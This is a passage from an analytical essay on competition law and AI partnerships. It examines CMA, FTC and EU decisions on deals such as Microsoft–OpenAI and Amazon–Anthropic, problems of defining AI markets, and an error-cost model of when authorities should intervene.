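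The CMA never decided whether Amazon's deals with Anthropic gave it material influence over the company. Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied a quarter or more of the British total, so it had no power to act in either case. The CMA therefore reached the result Manne and Auer wanted without endorsing their reasoning. In November 2024 it decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

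#### Hiring a company's staff

Manne and Auer were wrong about British law on acqui-hires, in which a company hires a startup's key staff, often with a licence to its technology, instead of buying the startup. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Microsoft had hired almost the whole team, which, together with the licence, let the team continue its old plans inside Microsoft. The CMA treated the deal as a merger and said that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough to count as one, even without other assets. It cited guidance it had last amended on 25 April 2024, two weeks before ICLE sent its comments.

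The deal also had to meet a size test. The CMA found that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of British visits to chatbots, but it reached this figure by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because it considered Microsoft to have material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI therefore helped bring the Inflection deal within the CMA's jurisdiction.

Manne and Auer were right about the effects of the deal. Pi had a very small share of visits and had struggled to keep its users. Competitors did not see its focus on emotional intelligence as much of a threat, and they could have copied the features Inflection was working on. The CMA cleared the deal because it would do little harm to competition.

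Even so, the case also undermines Manne and Auer's claim that purchases and acqui-hires by large technology firms carry little risk because they are not horizontal mergers (mergers between competitors). Microsoft and Inflection both offered chatbots and developed foundation models, and the CMA examined the deal as a horizontal merger in both areas. Manne and Auer's assumption will hold less often as incumbents become more successful at building AI.

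### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the largest, fits Manne and Auer's argument worst. The CMA's April 2024 invitation did not include it. The Justice Department's invitation covered AI in general, but Manne and Auer analysed the same three deals in their response. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). It held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and was the only supplier of OpenAI's computing power until January 2025.

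Events in November 2023 showed how much influence a partner may have without a seat on the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without first telling Microsoft. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and Microsoft said it would hire any who did. Four days after his dismissal, Altman was back in his job and most of the board was leaving.

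Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019, but by the time of the CMA's review it was too late to examine how Microsoft had gained that influence. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained the power to decide OpenAI's policy, and in March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had not. It relied especially on new agreements that let OpenAI get computing power from other companies. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

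The partners have since loosened their ties further. In an October 2025 restructuring, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power and disclosed a stake of about 27%, according to Vaithyanathan. This is good evidence for Auer's view that such ties can loosen without an order from an authority. But Microsoft gave up its observer's place on OpenAI's board and most of its exclusivity over computing power during the CMA's 15-month investigation. OpenAI's enormous need for computing power probably explains much of the change, though the investigation may have encouraged it.

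### The FTC's report and later acqui-hires

In January 2025, FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion of investment. The cloud companies had obtained "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" to varying degrees, according to the report, as quoted in *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025).

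The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers. As Tech Monitor reported, they also thought the terms made it harder for the startups to change providers and gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. These findings weaken the argument that a deal raises no competition concerns just because the stake is small or non-voting. But the staff described possible effects and did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented.

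Anthropic's later history supports Manne and Auer. Claude has grown rapidly, which makes Anthropic a strong competitor to OpenAI and to Google's own Gemini, and Amazon and Google helped to finance it. Having two incumbents as backers probably helped Anthropic, because it could sell its models through both clouds and turn to the other backer if one demanded too much. Inflection fared worse, because it remained a separate company but kept almost none of its staff.

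Authorities have mostly left such deals alone. By August 2026 four jurisdictions had reviewed eight transactions between AI developers and large technology firms, and by Vaithyanathan's count nearly all of them fell outside merger law. In 2026 Brazil's competition authority found that Google's deal with Character.AI, a chatbot startup, did too. But it ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection because it thought the deal was in substance an ordinary acquisition. To do so, it used a discretionary power over transactions too small to require notification. Vaithyanathan notes that advisory firms now describe deal structure as a main way to manage the risk of merger review. She also concedes that a test broad enough to catch every such arrangement would catch ordinary investments too.

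## Intervening early or waiting for evidence

An authority that reviews an AI deal has to judge how much power a company has before anyone knows how the market will develop. It usually starts by defining the relevant market. In the standard test, the authority imagines one company controlling every product in a proposed market and asks whether that company could profitably raise prices by 5% or 10%. If too many customers would switch to something else, the authority adds the alternative to the market and repeats the test. Once it has defined the market, it works out each company's share.

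### Which products compete with AI?

In July 2024 Manne and Auer, with three ICLE colleagues, told the Justice Department that nobody yet knew the boundaries of AI markets. They argued first that AI is many products. The chips that train models also run video games and mine cryptocurrency, and software that reads documents is no substitute for a driverless car. Second, they argued that some AI products compete with human work or ordinary software. A language model may take business from translators, writers and customer-service staff. An authority that ignores these rivals will define the market too narrowly and overstate the AI company's power.

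Suppose that businesses spend $100 million a year on machine translation, of which one company earns $60 million, and another $200 million on human translators. The company has 60% of a market for machine translation but only 20% of a market for all translation. (The figures are invented.)

The wider market is the right one only if human translators limit what the company can charge. If a translator costs $50 a page and the software costs 50 cents, the company could double its price and lose hardly any customers to human translators. Human work limits AI prices most when the two are about equal in quality and price. The argument is therefore probably weaker than it was in 2024, because AI has become much better and, by the OECD's figures, much cheaper. The first thing on Manne and Auer's own list of things to check is whether customers would substitute one for the other, so their method allows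 for this conclusion.

Dividing AI into many products can also reveal market power that a broad view hides. Competition among dozens of model developers isn't evidence of how much power Nvidia has in chips. ICLE similarly warned the European Commission that an artificially broad market could hide a firm's dominance in a niche. The variety of AI products is a good reason to examine each market separately, but it doesn't show in advance that the companies in them lack power.

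### Measuring markets that change quickly

In November 2026, Auer returned to measurement in *Special Issue* (Schrepel and Auer, 2026), the introduction to a collection of articles that the Network Law Review prepared with ICLE. He and Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, argue that market shares are often less relevant in digital markets, where many services are free and products change every few months. They write that a share measured today "may say little about next year".

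Market shares are also hard to measure for AI models. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, considers revenue, tokens processed, downloads and web traffic as measures. Downloads of an open-weight model, for example, don't show whether a company runs it for a million customers or never uses it. Where nobody can calculate full market shares, Thomas thinks authorities have to examine the effects on competition directly and make more use of surveys. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, argues that customers can switch easily or use several services at once, and cites the growth of Grok and DeepSeek as evidence that dominant positions are vulnerable.

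The chatbot market partly supports this. Claude's share has risen sharply, but ChatGPT has stayed in first place since 2023, and a lead that long is informative even if the shares below it change quickly.

Auer's new position also weakens some of his earlier evidence. In 2024 he and Manne used ChatGPT's large market share to argue that the incumbents' data gave them little advantage. If market shares are a poor predictor of the following year, ChatGPT's lead was weak evidence about whether Google would catch up.

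One alternative comes from Reiko Aoki, an economist at Japan's competition authority and Hitotsubashi University. Aoki (2026), in *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, proposes a dashboard of six indices:

- market power
- entry and scaling
- innovation
- market mobility
- switching
- access to strategic inputs

The weight of each index would vary between technologies and over time. For AI, the OECD's rising count of model developers would be reassuring about entry, and Claude's growth would be reassuring about mobility. Access to inputs would look much worse, because a few companies supply most of the chips and cloud services. The overall verdict would therefore depend heavily on the weights. A dashboard gives an authority a fuller picture than market shares do, but it makes it harder for companies to predict what the authority will object to.

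### The cost of being wrong

If the evidence is uncertain, an authority has to weigh two kinds of error. A false positive condemns harmless conduct, and a false negative allows harmful conduct. Call their costs *P* and *N*, and let *p* be the probability that the conduct is harmful. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*P*, while leaving the conduct alone has an expected cost of *pN*. Intervention is the better choice when

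*p* > *P* / (*P* + *N*).

In an example with invented numbers, an authority is deciding whether to ban an exclusive contract between a cloud company and an AI developer. It thinks there is a 35% chance that the contract is harmful. A harmful contract would cost customers 40 a year, while a needless ban would cost 60 because it would stop a useful deal.

| | Harm ends after one year | Harm lasts six years |
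|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false positive (*P*) | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of a false negative (*N*) | 40 | 240 |
| Probability of harm needed to intervene | 60% | 20% |
| Expected cost of intervening | 39 | 39 |
| Expected cost of leaving the contract alone | 14 | 84 |

The authority should leave the contract alone in the first case and ban it in the second because the harm would last longer in the second, even though the authority's estimate of the chance of harm is the same in both. Auer's position is therefore much stronger if new competitors soon wear down any advantage, while a market that tips and stays that way strongly favors his critics.

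In 1984 the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued that courts should worry more about condemning harmless conduct than about permitting harmful conduct, because competition tends to erode a monopoly while a mistaken precedent can last for decades. Manne and Auer rely on a newer argument for restraint by the law professor Jonathan Barnett, who says that authorities are especially likely to ban useful business practices when a market is young, because that is when they know least about them. But ignorance also makes it easier to overlook a harmful practice. Barnett's point supports waiting only if authorities can still repair the damage once they know more.

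Technology markets have corrected themselves both quickly and slowly. Windows kept nearly all of its market for more than a decade, while a leading AI model usually keeps its position for only a few months. Crémer and colleagues cited slow correction as the reason to shift the burden of proof in their report. According to Informa Connect, they saw no need to rethink the goals of competition law but wanted its methods to reflect a "change in 'error costs'" where lasting barriers protect strong firms.

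The Commission's September 2026 guidelines on dominant companies describe "winner-takes-all" dynamics, in which large scale, network effects and switching costs make a market prone to dominance. But Hovenkamp (2026) argues in *When Are Internet Platforms “Winner Take All”?* that most digital platforms with two groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, operate in competitive markets. In AI, the risk of dominance may differ by layer. The leading model has changed too often to suggest that a lead typically lasts six years, but leads in chips and cloud services look more durable.

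Authorities can also lower the cost of a false positive. If the ban in the example were a temporary order that cost only 20 when mistaken, the threshold would fall from 60% to about 33%, even if the harm lasted only one year. A short, reversible measure therefore needs less evidence than permanently blocking a merger, so authorities have options besides blocking it now or waiting for full proof.

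### The American investigations

At a Justice Department conference in May 2024, Kanter gave the official case for acting early. He said that AI's need for data and computing power could give dominant firms a substantial advantage, and that these firms might have a strong incentive to control new inventions. In July the Justice Department, the FTC, the European Commission and the CMA issued a joint statement repeating their worries about key inputs, leveraging and partnerships. Truth on the Market, a blog to which ICLE's scholars contribute, summarised the statement in an unsigned reply. The reply accepted that anticompetitive conduct could occur in AI but said enforcement needed more than "hypothetical risks".

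By then the American agencies had divided up possible investigations, with the Justice Department taking Nvidia and the FTC taking Microsoft and OpenAI. In remarks to Al Jazeera, which ICLE reprinted in *Dirk Auer on the DOJ/FTC AI Antitrust Investigation*, Auer said enforcers were "very keen to bring cases" because they thought, "rightly or wrongly", that they had acted too late against the previous generation of platforms. He doubted that a case would succeed, because generative AI seemed "very, very competitive" and startups benefited greatly from their deals with large companies. He also said longer reviews would delay investment.

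Auer told Quartz, in remarks reprinted in *Dirk Auer on the AI Antitrust Investigations*, that a case against Nvidia would probably concern rebates and the bundling of chips with services. He expected the cases against Microsoft and OpenAI to focus on their deals, and he thought the OpenAI case was relatively weak because the market was too young for anyone to hold a monopoly. He conceded that the burden of an investigation might help rivals catch up, though they could then face scrutiny themselves.

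These comments apply better to OpenAI than to Nvidia. Competition between chatbots does little to restrain a chipmaker that supplies most of their developers, and bundles or rebates can keep out competing chips no matter how many models there are.

Neither agency had sued any of the three over AI by the time Kanter left office in December 2024 and Khan left in January 2025. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the FTC was continuing its Microsoft inquiry under its new chair, Andrew Ferguson. That July, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review investigations from the previous administration, so that none would "unduly burden AI innovation". The lack of an early suit is consistent with Auer's doubts, but it could equally reflect slow investigations or the change of government.

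An older case, which the Justice Department brought in 2020 over ordinary search, has had more effect on AI. In September 2025 Judge Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini as well as for search, and ordered it to share some search data with qualified competitors. The case supports Auer's view that existing law can cover AI, but it took almost five years to produce a remedy.

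### Late enforcement and private power

Khan and Kanter are neo-Brandeisians, a school named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Its members want antitrust to limit concentrated private power as well as protect consumers. In a 2016 essay that Manne and Auer quote, Khan and K. Sabeel Rahman described Amazon, Google and Uber as having "a new form of economic power", distinct from conventional monopoly. They thought that companies could use data and algorithms to harm competition in ways that outsiders can't see. If they were right, an authority that waits for visible harm may act too late.

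The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, applied similar reasoning in *Confronting Tech Power* (2023). Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argued that AI depends on data and computing power that a few large companies control, and that companies should show they are not doing harm instead of leaving the public and regulators to find it afterwards. The Open Markets Institute, a Washington group that campaigns against monopoly, took a similar view in *AI in the Public Interest* (2023). In it, Barry Lynn, Max von Thun and Karina Montoya urged governments to use their existing powers over the companies that control AI's infrastructure before those companies became entrenched.

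Much of this is a factual claim about timing that evidence could in principle settle. Researchers can observe whether the market for models tips, whether startups can change cloud providers, and whether late remedies restore competition. The evidence so far favours Auer on models, but AI Now and Open Markets have a stronger case on infrastructure, because the companies they worried about still supply most of the newcomers.

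Other claims concern the aims of antitrust. A company might supply 80% of AI assistants, keep its service cheap and improving, and also decide which news sources hundreds of millions of people see. Under the consumer welfare standard, the company's size would not justify intervention unless its conduct also harmed consumers. Many neo-Brandeisians would object to the power itself. Kanter hinted at this concern in 2024 when he said that control of AI could affect "free expression itself", and evidence of lower prices would not address it.

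A difference in aims also changes the error-cost calculation. Suppose Auer and a neo-Brandeisian agree that the contract in the earlier example has a 50% chance of being harmful, and that any harm to customers would end after a year. Auer puts that harm at 40. The neo-Brandeisian adds 50 for the company's political influence, which raises *N* to 90 and lowers the threshold from 60% to 40%. Auer would leave the contract alone and the neo-Brandeisian would ban it, although they agree on every fact. A critic could fairly ask where the 50 comes from, since political influence is much harder to measure than a price.

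### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the EU's ex ante law for large platforms. Under it, the European Commission has designated seven companies as "gatekeepers", which must follow a list of duties for 23 of their services. A company normally qualifies if it has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a "core platform service" that has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. These services include search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants, but there is no general category for AI.

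In its response to the law's first review, ICLE opposed adding a category for AI. It argued that AI is not a single service, because software that reads X-rays doesn't compete with a model that predicts the shape of proteins. This is true, but most of the proposals the Commission received were narrower, such as a category for generative AI models and chatbots. ICLE argues more persuasively against the narrower idea, saying that nobody knows yet which kinds of AI service will last, so fixed duties could stop developers from trying new features and designs. It prefers case-by-case enforcement of competition law.

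The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), published in April with the review, took a middle course. The Commission didn't propose a new category, but it will consider whether some AI services already count as virtual assistants and whether to open a formal investigation into adding AI to the list. Many respondents wanted the current rules strictly enforced, and many others wanted them extended. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, asked for caution for reasons much like ICLE's.

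The law also has ways to correct both kinds of error. The Commission can designate a company that misses the numerical thresholds, and a company that meets them can argue that it is not an important gateway. Of 15 such arguments, the Commission accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five further. ICLE complains that a company must "manifestly call into question" the presumption against it, while the Commission can rely on looser criteria to designate a service. The seven successes suggest that companies can meet this standard, though they bear a burden that would fall on the authority in an ordinary antitrust case.

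Because AI is not on the list, the duties can cover Gemini where Google builds it into Android or Search, but they don't cover ChatGPT, which has more users, unless it fits an existing category. If incumbents are the most likely challengers to OpenAI, as Manne and Auer argued in 2024, the law may restrain a challenger but not the market leader. This favours either lighter rules for Google or similar rules for OpenAI.

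ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper on AI agents, argues for rethinking the DMA altogether, because agents could become the main way people search and shop and the law's drafters didn't have them in mind. The paper warns against new ex ante rules before the market settles. It also says that DMA enforcement already addresses concerns about large companies building AI into their own products, which is a considerable concession to ex ante regulation. By contrast, a study involving the University of Passau found the law "surprisingly future-proof" for AI agents, although it recommended some clarifications.

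#### Android and Google Search

The white paper refers to enforcement against Google. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered the company to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*. Google has until January 2027 to share the data and until July 2027 to give other assistants the same access to Android as Gemini, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*.

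ICLE objects to duties of this kind mainly on security grounds, because a feature that Google opens to an honest developer may also become available to a dishonest one. The two orders will probably affect competition differently. Hagiu and Wright's model predicts that sharing data helps consumers when one firm is far ahead, as Google is in search. But Google trails OpenAI in chatbots, and the Commission has said that chatbots with search functions may be among the recipients of the data. The data-sharing order could therefore strengthen OpenAI's position in chatbots while weakening Google's in search.

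#### WhatsApp

The Commission's case against Meta rests on ordinary competition law instead of the DMA. Meta's new terms for business users kept rival AI assistants off WhatsApp, and Meta later offered to let them back for a fee. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered it to restore access during the investigation, for at most three years. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*) and argued that competition "can be lost long before a final decision" (The Irish Times, 2026, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*).

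Meta said it would appeal. It objects that some of the world's largest companies will get a paid product free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. In the full decision, the Commission found a risk of irreparable harm and rejected Meta's argument that rivals could do without WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The order fits ICLE's demand for case-by-case enforcement, but it comes before the Commission has proved a violation. Because the order is temporary, a mistake should do less harm than a mistaken permanent ban would, although Meta may not recover three years of lost fees. The claim that every rival would suffer irreparable harm is harder to accept. ChatGPT is popular enough that it could very probably survive without WhatsApp, but a small European developer with no phone, browser or famous name may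 have few other ways to reach people and could run out of money before the investigation ends.
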